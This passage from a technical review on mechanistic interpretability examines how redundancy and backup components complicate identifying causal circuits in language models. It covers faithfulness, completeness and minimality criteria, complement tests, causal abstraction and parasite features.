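Backups are hard to find because a completely dormant one can look identical to an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it in the intact network can always separate the two. Their method ablates each head with the name movers present and again without them, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed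 other trios of heads, even though this did similar damage, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

An experimenter using this method must already know which components to remove first. The method also detects only components whose effects depend on one another. In the running example, every component adds one unit to the total whether or not 79 others are missing, so removing some doesn't increase the effect of the others, and the method finds nothing.

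### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit, and let *F*(*C*) be the average margin when everything outside *C* is at baseline. *C* ∖ *K* means the circuit without the components in *K*.

- *Faithfulness*: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit.
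- *Minimality*: for every member *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of other members for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

Redundancy is a problem for all three. A network might have two heads, P and Q, joined by an OR gate, so that the score is 1 if either head is active and 0 otherwise. In the running example, *F* is 1 if the network answers A and 0 if it answers B.

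P alone gives a score of 1, just as the whole network does. A circuit containing only P is therefore perfectly *faithful*, even though it leaves out half the causes. In the running example, any 121 components form a faithful circuit that leaves out the other 79. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit missed the model's margin of 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative heads missed it by only 0.1, so it was more faithful even though it left out known parts of the mechanism.

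Faithfulness is a much stricter test when it measures the margin instead of the answer. The running example has a margin of 79.5, so a circuit needs 190 of the 200 components to come within 13% of it, which means the circuit isn't small.

The circuit containing only P fails *completeness* because it omits Q. If we remove P from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the network still has Q and scores 1. In the running example, only the full set of 200 is complete. Even a circuit of 199 fails, because if we remove 79 of its members from both, the circuit has 120 left and gives B, while the network has 121 left and gives A.

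That failure is hard to find because the experimenter has to remove exactly 79 of the 199 members. With any other number removed, the circuit and the network give the same answer. A randomly chosen subset has 79 members with a probability of about 0.0008. Comparing margins instead doesn't help. In an additive network, removing *K* lowers both margins by the same amount, so the completeness test only repeats the faithfulness test.

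Wang and colleagues could not check every subset either. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. But a greedy search, which built up *K* one head at a time, found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete by this criterion. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

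A simple *minimality* test would remove one member at a time and reject any whose removal makes no difference. It would reject P, Q and all 200 components of the running example, because none is needed while the others remain. Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting the experimenter first remove a set *K* of other members. P matters once Q is gone, and any of the 200 matters once 79 others are gone. *K* plays the same role as a contingency in the original Halpern–Pearl definition. With suitable choices of *K*, removing any node of the GPT-2 circuit changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

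This repair makes minimality too lenient to select a circuit. In the running example, circuits of 121, 150 and 200 components all pass, because in each case we can remove members until exactly 121 remain. Completeness then rules out all but the circuit of 200, so these criteria, applied strictly, select the list of every contributor.

### Complement tests

Because checking every subset is impossible, many researchers now check only one: they remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, combine this complement test with a faithfulness test. If *m* is the average margin and ∅ means that all the candidate components are ablated, their scores are

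faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

completeness = [*m*(*M* ∖ *C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves none of the score. The circuit containing only P fails on completeness, because Q still produces the full score when P is removed.

In the running example, however, a circuit of 121 components passes both tests when judged only by the answer. By itself it gives A, and the 79 components left after its removal give B. A complement test based on answers detects an omission only if the omitted components can produce the answer by themselves. The margin is more informative. By the formulas above, this circuit has a faithfulness of 0.605 and a completeness of 0.395, because the missing components still supply 79 of the 200 units. In any additive network the two scores add up to 1, so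 a circuit can be perfect on both only if the components outside it contribute nothing overall.

This makes the results of Arora and colleagues good evidence for compact circuits. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does" and not "do". They chose MLP neurons using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Earlier studies needed far more neurons, largely because they looked at an MLP's output after it had mixed its neurons. Looking at the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, without retraining the model to be sparse.

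The scores measure net effects, so neurons outside the circuit could still push in opposite directions and cancel out. A circuit of 200 neurons can also be redundant itself. If each neuron added one unit towards an answer that needed 121, the circuit would get perfect scores even though no single neuron in it was needed.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports complement tests on 75 circuits in the Pythia family of language models. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. This is strong evidence that the circuits contained something necessary. However, accuracy can fall to zero while many smaller contributions remain, as it does with 79 components out of 200.

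Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their independence test, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the full model's from one example to the next. If it does, some relevant information has survived. They also test whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other and, in a minimality test, whether removing any of the circuit's edges matters less than removing an edge added at random. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Four circuits discovered in trained models did worse. The one for repeating sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for completing documentation in code passed only minimality, and those for indirect objects and for comparing years failed all three.

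These circuits still have some value despite the failures, since Shi and colleagues found them to be far from random subnetworks. Also, the minimality test removes edges one at a time, so it can class a backup head's connection as unnecessary because the main head is still working.

### Noising, denoising and logic gates

The prompt an experiment starts from also affects whether it detects redundancy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two procedures that use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. *Noising* runs the clean prompt with a component's activity taken from the corrupted one, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt with a component's activity taken from the clean one, which tests whether the component is sufficient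 to restore the behaviour.

The two procedures give different results for different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | No effect | Restores the output |
| AND gate | Breaks the output | No effect |
| Sum, measured by the score | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| 121 of 200 needed, measured by the answer | No effect | No effect |

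Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of main and backup heads as an OR gate, and admit that this fits badly with the usual definition of a circuit. In practice the backup often compensates only partly. They cite an earlier experiment in which it made up for about 70% of the loss, so the main component's effect was still visible.

Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of each AND gate and each sum, but only one edge of each OR gate. Which edge a search keeps may depend on the order it tests them in. The smallest circuit that passes a complement test contains every edge of each OR gate and each sum, but only one edge of each AND gate, because removing one edge disables the gate.

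To solve this, they run both procedures and compare the results. They class edges that only noising finds as parts of AND gates, edges that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates, and edges that both find as parts of sums. The classification works only if the two procedures return circuits of similar size. Otherwise, an edge that belongs to a sum may appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled.

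On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a circuit found with both procedures did more damage than removing a circuit of equal size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less when Chen and colleagues repeated the search from 30 random starting points. But they were no more faithful, as we should expect if the additional edges are redundant. In the circuit for indirect objects, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. So the gates seem to reflect real structure in the model.

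The running example does not fit any of these gates. Its score is a sum, but its answer depends on a threshold of 121 out of 200, which lies between an OR gate's threshold of one and an AND gate's threshold of 200. Classifying its edges as parts of a sum would describe the score correctly but would not show that the answer had more support than it needed.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers generally prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

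*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network applies it to all six components. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals *x*₂. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the network for every input.

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one member whose removal makes it unfaithful. The first five components qualify because *v*₁ is essential to them.
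- In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any single member makes it unfaithful. An example is *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. Removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, because they cancel.
- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, removing any group of members makes it unfaithful. An example is *v*₂ and *v*₄.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest faithful circuit in the whole network. Here it is *v*₁ alone.

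A locally minimal circuit can contain a pair of components that can be removed together, because their effects cancel. This cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under this condition, removing dispensable components one by one always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

The running example meets this condition, and the same circuits, the sets of 121 components, satisfy all four grades, so a stricter definition doesn't help us choose among them. In the OR gate, P alone and Q alone are both cardinally minimal, while the circuit containing both isn't even quasi-minimal, so requiring a smaller circuit conflicts with requiring a complete one.

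The grades diverge when contributions differ in size. In the earlier network, ten components add ten units each and a hundred add one each. The smallest faithful circuit has 31 members, with all ten large components and 21 small ones. But a subset-minimal circuit can have as many as 94, with three large components and 91 small ones. A search that removes the large components first can therefore return a circuit about three times as big as necessary, even though none of its components is dispensable.

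Hadad and colleagues also link circuits to *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. In the running example, the smallest blocking sets are the sets of 80 that count as causes under Halpern's modified definition. This gives a practical way to work out how small a circuit could be, provided that some blocking sets are small enough to find. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, a search that would find none in the running example because the network can lose any 79 components without changing its output.

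The tests used small image classifiers and software that can prove a property holds for every input in a continuous range. For handwritten digits, circuits found in the ordinary way averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% stayed faithful under all slight changes to the image. Circuits with a proof of faithfulness were only about three neurons larger, averaging 15.8, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Nobody can yet obtain such proofs for large language models.

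### Query circuits

The circuits described so far explain a type of behaviour, averaged over many prompts. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They score a circuit by how closely it reproduces the model's performance *L* on a prompt *q*, relative to the difference that corrupting the prompt makes:

score = 1 − min(|*L*(*M*, *q*) − *L*(*C*, *q*)| / |*L*(*M*, *q*) − *L*(*M*, *q*′)|, 1)

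Here *q*′ is the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as the model does on *q*. A circuit that overshoots the model's performance gets the same score as one that falls short by the same amount.

Standard methods for finding circuits did poorly on single prompts because their estimates of each edge's importance were noisy. Wu and Barez noticed that a search could fail on a question but succeed on a paraphrase of it, so they generated nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from each version, and kept the one that best reproduced the model's performance on the original question.

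The test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice, exam-style questions. Circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, or 1.3%, had an average score of 0.6. The standard method needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to do as well. Much of the apparent need for large circuits therefore came from the search method rather than the model.

If support were spread evenly, as in the running example, a circuit would need 120 of the 200 components, or 60%, to score 0.6 on the margin. The comparison with Wu and Barez's 1.3% is loose, because they measured probabilities, which can recover before the margin does, but the difference is still large.

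These circuits can also be used to reduce bias. In GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features in circuits for sentences on which the model showed a strong gender bias. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the highest-scoring circuits and 0.23 with the lowest-scoring ones.

But 5,000 edges is hardly a brief explanation, and a score of 0.6 leaves a lot out. The score also measures only faithfulness, so a query circuit can score well while omitting any number of redundant causes. For one sentence about indirect objects, Wu and Barez compared several 500-edge circuits and found that they all had 66 edges in common, which they take as preliminary evidence of a shared core. The other edges varied, as they would if each search had kept a different member of the same OR gates. People who doubt that compact causes exist rely heavily on low overlap like this.

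### The animacy study

A direct way to look for redundancy is to delete a circuit and search for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026) did this for the distinction between people and things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing, such as a storm. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle compared the average scores of more than 400 words for people with those of a similar number of words for things, in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They kept only the pairs of sentences on which a model showed the right preferences, which were just under half.

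For each model, Punzo and colleagues found the smallest circuit in their search with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. It contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the others. These fairly large circuits contained a much smaller core. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to less than 0.1 in every model. They then tried removing more than 100 other sets of 20 high-ranking edges in each model, and none reduced it below 0.58.

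Next, they removed the entire circuit and ran the search again on what remained. The best replacement in any model had a faithfulness of about 0.0004. When they removed only the 20 core edges, the best replacement reached 0.056.

If the effect had been spread evenly across many components, much more of it would have remained. In the running example, a circuit with 85% faithfulness on the margin has 170 components, and the other 30 supply 15% of the effect. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that many independent parts of these models each added a little support for the right kind of word.

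The result is weaker evidence about redundancy later in the network. The connection from the input to the first MLP had one of the highest scores, and information about the verb seems to pass through it. Cutting such a connection could disable every later component that depends on it, including any backups. That would explain why removing 20 edges made thousands of others useless. To find redundancy among the later components, an experimenter would have to leave the early connections intact and remove only the later part of the circuit.

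Punzo and colleagues state that their test does not rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might appear only with a different objective or range of prompts, or it might consist of "a much larger non-compact set of edges". Their other experiments give some evidence for the last possibility. When they changed both the sentences and the kind of answer, using names instead of common nouns, the circuits chose the right kind of answer 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. Parts of the network outside the circuit must therefore have been doing closely related work.

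## The view that the cause is a coarser variable

On this view, the cause of an overdetermined output is a *coarse variable*, which stands for the joint activity of many components, such as their sum. The tally was a but-for cause of Mr B's 11–0 win because he would have lost if it had been 5–6, although no single vote was a but-for cause. In the running example, the cause is the total S, and it makes no difference which components supplied the units.

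This explanation is much shorter than a list of 200 components or 10⁵⁷ sets, and it shows the surplus, since S was 200 and A needed 121. It also avoids an arbitrary choice among equally good circuits. An experimenter can also change the total. In a transformer, it corresponds to the position of the residual stream along one direction, and the experimenter can shift that position just before the network computes its scores, without changing any component.

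Under Halpern's modified definition, S = 200 is a cause by itself, because the answer would have been B if S had been 100. But every set of 80 components is also a cause, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the total. The usual reason comes from an argument about how detailed a cause should be.

### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's redness caused the pecking, not its exact shade. The philosopher James Woodward applied the idea to the choice of variables. A well-chosen variable separates the changes that would alter the effect from those that would not.

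A list of the 200 active components is too specific in the same way as the exact shade, because most of its detail makes no difference to the answer. But S = 200 is also too specific, because A would have won with 199. The proportional cause is that S was at least 121, just as Mr B won because he got at least six votes. If we want to explain the margin instead of the answer, every unit matters and S = 200 is proportional. How coarse the proportional cause is therefore depends on what we want to explain.

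Unlike the number of components an experimenter has to remove, the threshold of 121 doesn't depend on the baseline.

Proportionality is less convincing as a test of whether something is a cause at all, since it is natural to say that the scarlet triangle made the pigeon peck. If we treat proportionality as advice about explanation, we can count each of the 200 components as a cause and still hold that the total explains the answer better.

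### When components form a legitimate group

A variable can replace a group of components only if every way of producing the same value of that variable has the same effect on the rest of the network.

The number of active components passes this test in the running example, because any 150 of them produce A and any 120 produce B. It fails the test in the earlier network, where ten components add ten units each and a hundred add one each. If 100 components are active there, the total is 100 when all of them are small, so the output is B, but 190 when ten of them are large, so the output is A. The count determines the output only if it is at most 30 or at least 103. The weighted sum passes the test because the output depends only on that sum.

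A sum can also fail to determine the output if some members of the group have other effects. Suppose one of the 200 equal components also switches on an opponent that subtracts five units. With 123 components active, A wins unless that component is among them. The group variable then has to include the opponent's contribution.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the requirement formally. They divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of a simpler, high-level model, and may leave some variables out. Each group has a rule that translates its activity into a value of the high-level variable. The simpler model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention that has a translation,

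translation of (network's result after the intervention) = model's result after the translated intervention

The network gives B if we set the 200 components to any pattern with 118 active, and the simpler model gives B if we set S to 118. Geiger and colleagues also give a small example of a grouping that fails. In their example, a variable X is 0 or 1, and Y equals X + 2. If we merge both values of X into one, the simpler model cannot determine whether Y should be 2 or 3.

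A group can also represent something that none of its members represents alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that receives two pairs of objects. It decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. If each object is coded as 0 or 1, two neurons compare the first pair:

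*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

Both neurons are 0 if the objects match. If the objects differ, one neuron is 1, and the order of the objects determines which one. The next layer uses only their sum, so both orders have the same effect. Together, the neurons form a variable for "same or different".

This variable is more informative than S. Every output of a language model has a coarse cause like S, namely that the chosen token had the highest score. Saying that A won because its support passed the threshold adds little to saying that A won, since it doesn't explain where the support came from. A useful coarse variable has to come earlier in the computation and represent something about the input, as the signal for a repeated name does in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects.

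### Variables that no set of neurons carries

Such variables are harder to find in trained networks because several of them usually overlap in the same neurons. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, two neurons encode two yes-or-no facts along axes tilted by 20°, so neither neuron corresponds to either fact. Rotating the axes back by 20° separates the two facts.

When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs of objects, they found no set of neurons that served as the "same or different" variable. They did find one after rotating a layer's activity, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of neurons. The method for finding such a rotation is called *distributed alignment search*:

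1. Write down an algorithm that contains the proposed variable.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Replace the base's values along the chosen axes with the source's values, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to make them agree more often.

The score is the proportion of swaps, on examples not used for training, in which the network and the algorithm agree. The inserted values come from a real input, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose an arbitrary value such as zero.

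*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions may not show where the network represents each high-level variable. Locating the variables requires separately matching particular variables to particular parts of the network.

### Supernodes and feature families

In their 2025 work on circuit tracing, researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's MLPs with a larger set of features that were easier to interpret, then drew *attribution graphs*, each for a single prompt. A graph's nodes are mainly the features active on its prompt, and its edges show how strongly one feature directly affects another. The graphs were still hard to read after the researchers removed the least important nodes, so they grouped features with related meanings and roles into *supernodes* by hand.

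One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a supernode for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced its activity with that of features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the group as a whole represented the state. It is weaker evidence that the features form one variable, because the swap doesn't establish that different mixtures of Texas features would have had the same effect. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary the individual features while keeping the group's overall value fixed.

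The graphs also leave out part of the computation, because the replacement features reproduce the model imperfectly and pruning removes more. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Grouping can also correct for apparent redundancy that results from how finely the researcher has divided the network's activity. In *feature splitting*, a method that can use more features divides one broad feature into several narrower ones. A single feature for Texas might become separate features for its cities, politics and geography. Removing one of these may then do little, even though removing the original feature would have changed the answer.

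### Different circuits for the same task

If the exact parts matter less than what they compute together, circuits with different parts should do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, then has to produce the target.

All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture weighted by frequency. The copying rule was the same in all five conditions, so differences between circuits could not be due to a change of task. The researchers searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced the 75 circuits used in the complement tests described earlier.

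The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, measured as the edges they shared divided by all the edges in either. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6%. Repeating the search with new prompts therefore changed the selected edges a lot, and changing the word frequency as well changed them only slightly more.

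Yet the circuits were nearly interchangeable. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others. In the smallest, the gains were 12 and 10 points. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

Alone, the edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

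The paper compares this pattern to overdetermination. When any one of several routes would work, a search that removes edges one at a time has to keep one of them, and small differences between prompts can determine which.

The circuits did share important parts. Copying of this kind uses heads that record which token came before each position, and *induction heads*, which use that record to find the earlier match and copy what followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of induction heads belonged to the shared core. The results therefore support describing the computation by its heads and their functions, with the connections between heads varying. They don't show that the same computation could run on entirely different components.

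The researchers also swapped the residual stream between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap worked best near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the stream may already contain the answer however the network reached it.

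A control experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms when they exist. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results like those for copying, with edges specific to one band giving 94% to 99% as much benefit on the others.

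It remains unclear how much of the variation comes from the network and how much from the search. The paper finds direct evidence that the search is unstable and that several small circuits work equally well. It is still unknown whether the models contain several independent routes, and finding out would require removing several circuits together. Removing one circuit almost always ended copying, which is evidence against a complete spare route.

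The study also found that a coarser description can conceal missing parts. The shared core's accuracy was 51% to 99%, depending on the model, with every outgoing connection from its components kept, and 12% to 62% with only the connections the search had selected.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026) take a similar approach to comparing whole models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter the components outside a model's circuit to produce variants that should still work the same way. If the variants' internal activity resembles the original model's no more closely than it resembles a second model's, the two models probably share a mechanism.

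They tested the method on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each procedure. The four procedures that sort the list had an average similarity score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count. On sentences about indirect objects, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. All these networks could do their task, so the method detects more than shared behaviour.

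It does rely on knowing which components are irrelevant, which is difficult when a network has unused backups.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The most serious objection is that researchers can find whatever variable they look for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any mapping from a network's activity to an algorithm's variables is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that would produce it. The network must also have enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

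These assumptions are fairly mild. If a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible translation can compute the value that any proposed variable should have, then select a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The translation can therefore produce the match between the algorithm and the network, even if the network doesn't use the variable.

The experiments support this. The task was to identify indirect objects, and the proposed algorithm used a variable that recorded the order in which the names appeared. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible non-linear translation to match this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to trained models too small to do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, the match was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after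 about 3,000 steps.

One reply is to restrict the translation. Linear translations, which include rotations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in line with the model's own. Later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly, which gives some reason to expect linear variables. But some networks store information non-linearly, and linear translations alone will miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and know of no principled way to trade a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

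Another reply is to require that the translation also work on new inputs. The flexible translation failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction worthless. Even a contrived translation gives an experimenter real control over the network, so they accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they hold that a good explanation should, among other things, predict behaviour in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging "same or different", we can expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. They cite evidence that variables found with linear translations help predict how language models handle altered versions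 of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

This reply works best for general abilities. Geiger and colleagues concede that if we wanted to explain only one narrowly defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what we could demand beyond a minimal kind of match. Asking why a model gave one particular answer comes close to that case. Even then, a researcher has to test the proposed cause on other prompts to rule out contrived variables.

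### Parasite features

Restricting the translation and testing it on new examples may still not be enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It appeared to show that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether Pythia-1b uses a singular or plural verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The translation worked on held-out sentences, even though the model does not choose verbs this way.

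It worked by joining two unrelated directions in the model's activity. One separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other pushes the output towards a singular or plural verb. Swapping a value along a mixture of the two makes a difference in gender change the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear translation of this kind exists whenever the two directions are present and the examples are separated clearly enough. Under stricter conditions, a pure rotation can do the same.

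The example about gender is implausible, but another example from the same work is quite plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. The search found such a variable, and changing it shifted the answer by ten, as expected. But removing the two dimensions the search found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing two random dimensions.

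That result suggests that the model doesn't use the variable, but overdetermination makes the result ambiguous. Removing a genuine variable that has a backup would also leave the output intact, and the paper acknowledges that models can compensate in this way. Rejecting every variable that the network doesn't need will therefore exclude redundant causes along with parasites.

The geometry of the variable provides evidence that doesn't depend on removal. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to different points in the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carrying variable, the prompts separated along one direction while the answers changed along a perpendicular one, so the difference between the prompts could not have been what changed the answer.

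## The view that no compact cause exists

Two searches for the cause of one output can return different circuits, and a coarse variable that passes its tests may still be a parasite. Some researchers conclude that a brief, unique causal explanation is often unavailable. That conclusion can mean three different things:

- No short explanation exists, because any adequate account has to list a large part of the network.
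- Many short explanations exist, and nothing makes one of them better than the rest.
- A short explanation exists, but nobody can feasibly find it.

If we describe the running example by its components, the first two claims are partly true. A cause must contain at least 80 components and a sufficient set at least 121, and there are about 10⁵⁷ causes and 10⁵⁷ sufficient sets of those minimum sizes. The third claim is false, because anyone who knows what each component contributes can write down a sufficient set immediately.

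### Two subgraphs for one task

The strongest evidence for many interchangeable explanations comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They argue against the assumption that each ability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small, and their main task was completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They looked for *sheaves*, which are subgraphs that can do a task while every other edge carries zero.

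Their search gives each edge an adjustable number that controls how likely the search is to keep it. Training then minimises

loss = task error + *λ*₁ × size + *λ*₂ × incompleteness + *λ*₃ × overlap

The first three terms come from an existing method. They favour subgraphs that do the task, have few edges and leave little of the ability in the rest of the network. The overlap term is new and penalises every edge that an earlier run used.

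With this penalty, the search found two subgraphs, A and B, that both chose the right name on every prompt. A had 1,158 edges and B had 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of those in at least one of them. In eight other tests, on grammar and code documentation, the pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, but A and B shared about twice as many edges as two random subgraphs of their sizes would, which is about 46. The 4.1% overlap is also unusually low. In a separate series of runs with the penalty, the first two subgraphs overlapped by 12.9%, and without the penalty a pair overlapped by 18.5%.

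Chen and colleagues argue that several subgraphs support the task at the same time during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become active only after damage. But B does not behave like an independent spare. When A is removed from the model, accuracy falls to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of B's edges remain. Either B depends heavily on the few edges it shares with A, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

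Testing a subgraph alone also makes success easier. When every other edge carries zero, nothing outside the subgraph pushes towards the wrong name, so even a slight preference for the right one counts as success. In the running example, by contrast, the rival keeps its score of 120.5 whatever we remove, and any two sufficient sets of 121 components must share at least 42. Subgraphs can have almost no overlap only when each can succeed with much less than half of the available support.

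### Eleven edges in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in every subgraph. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the runs do not converge on a common core.

The intersection is small partly because adding runs can shrink it but never enlarge it. In the running example, even three sufficient sets may share no components, because together they can leave out 237 and there are only 200. More surprisingly, the real intersection did not vanish. With random subgraphs of these sizes, the expected number of edges common to all 20 would be less than 10⁻²⁵. The actual number fell to 11 on the sixteenth run and stayed there for the last four, even though the search favored subgraphs without those edges.

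These 11 edges alone also produced the right name more than 90% of the time. So most of the edges differed between runs, but the shared ones can do most of the task. Measuring overlap by counting edges hides this, because it gives a crucial edge the same weight as a useless one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra edges may be noise.

The subgraphs also differ much less in their components than in their edges. A and B used 68% and 73% of the model's components, with an overlap of 64%. Although each subgraph has relatively few edges, an explanation that involves more than two thirds of a network's components is not brief.

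### Stricter matching and other baselines

Subgraphs overlap more when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues trained some subgraphs only to get the task right and others to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the name task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when trained only to get the task right and by 34% when trained to match the probabilities. On code documentation, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%.

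One suggestion is that matching all the probabilities forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. This is a fair point if we want to explain only the choice between two names. But that choice carries very little information, and many different computations can get it right. Fewer explanations can also account for how confident the model was.

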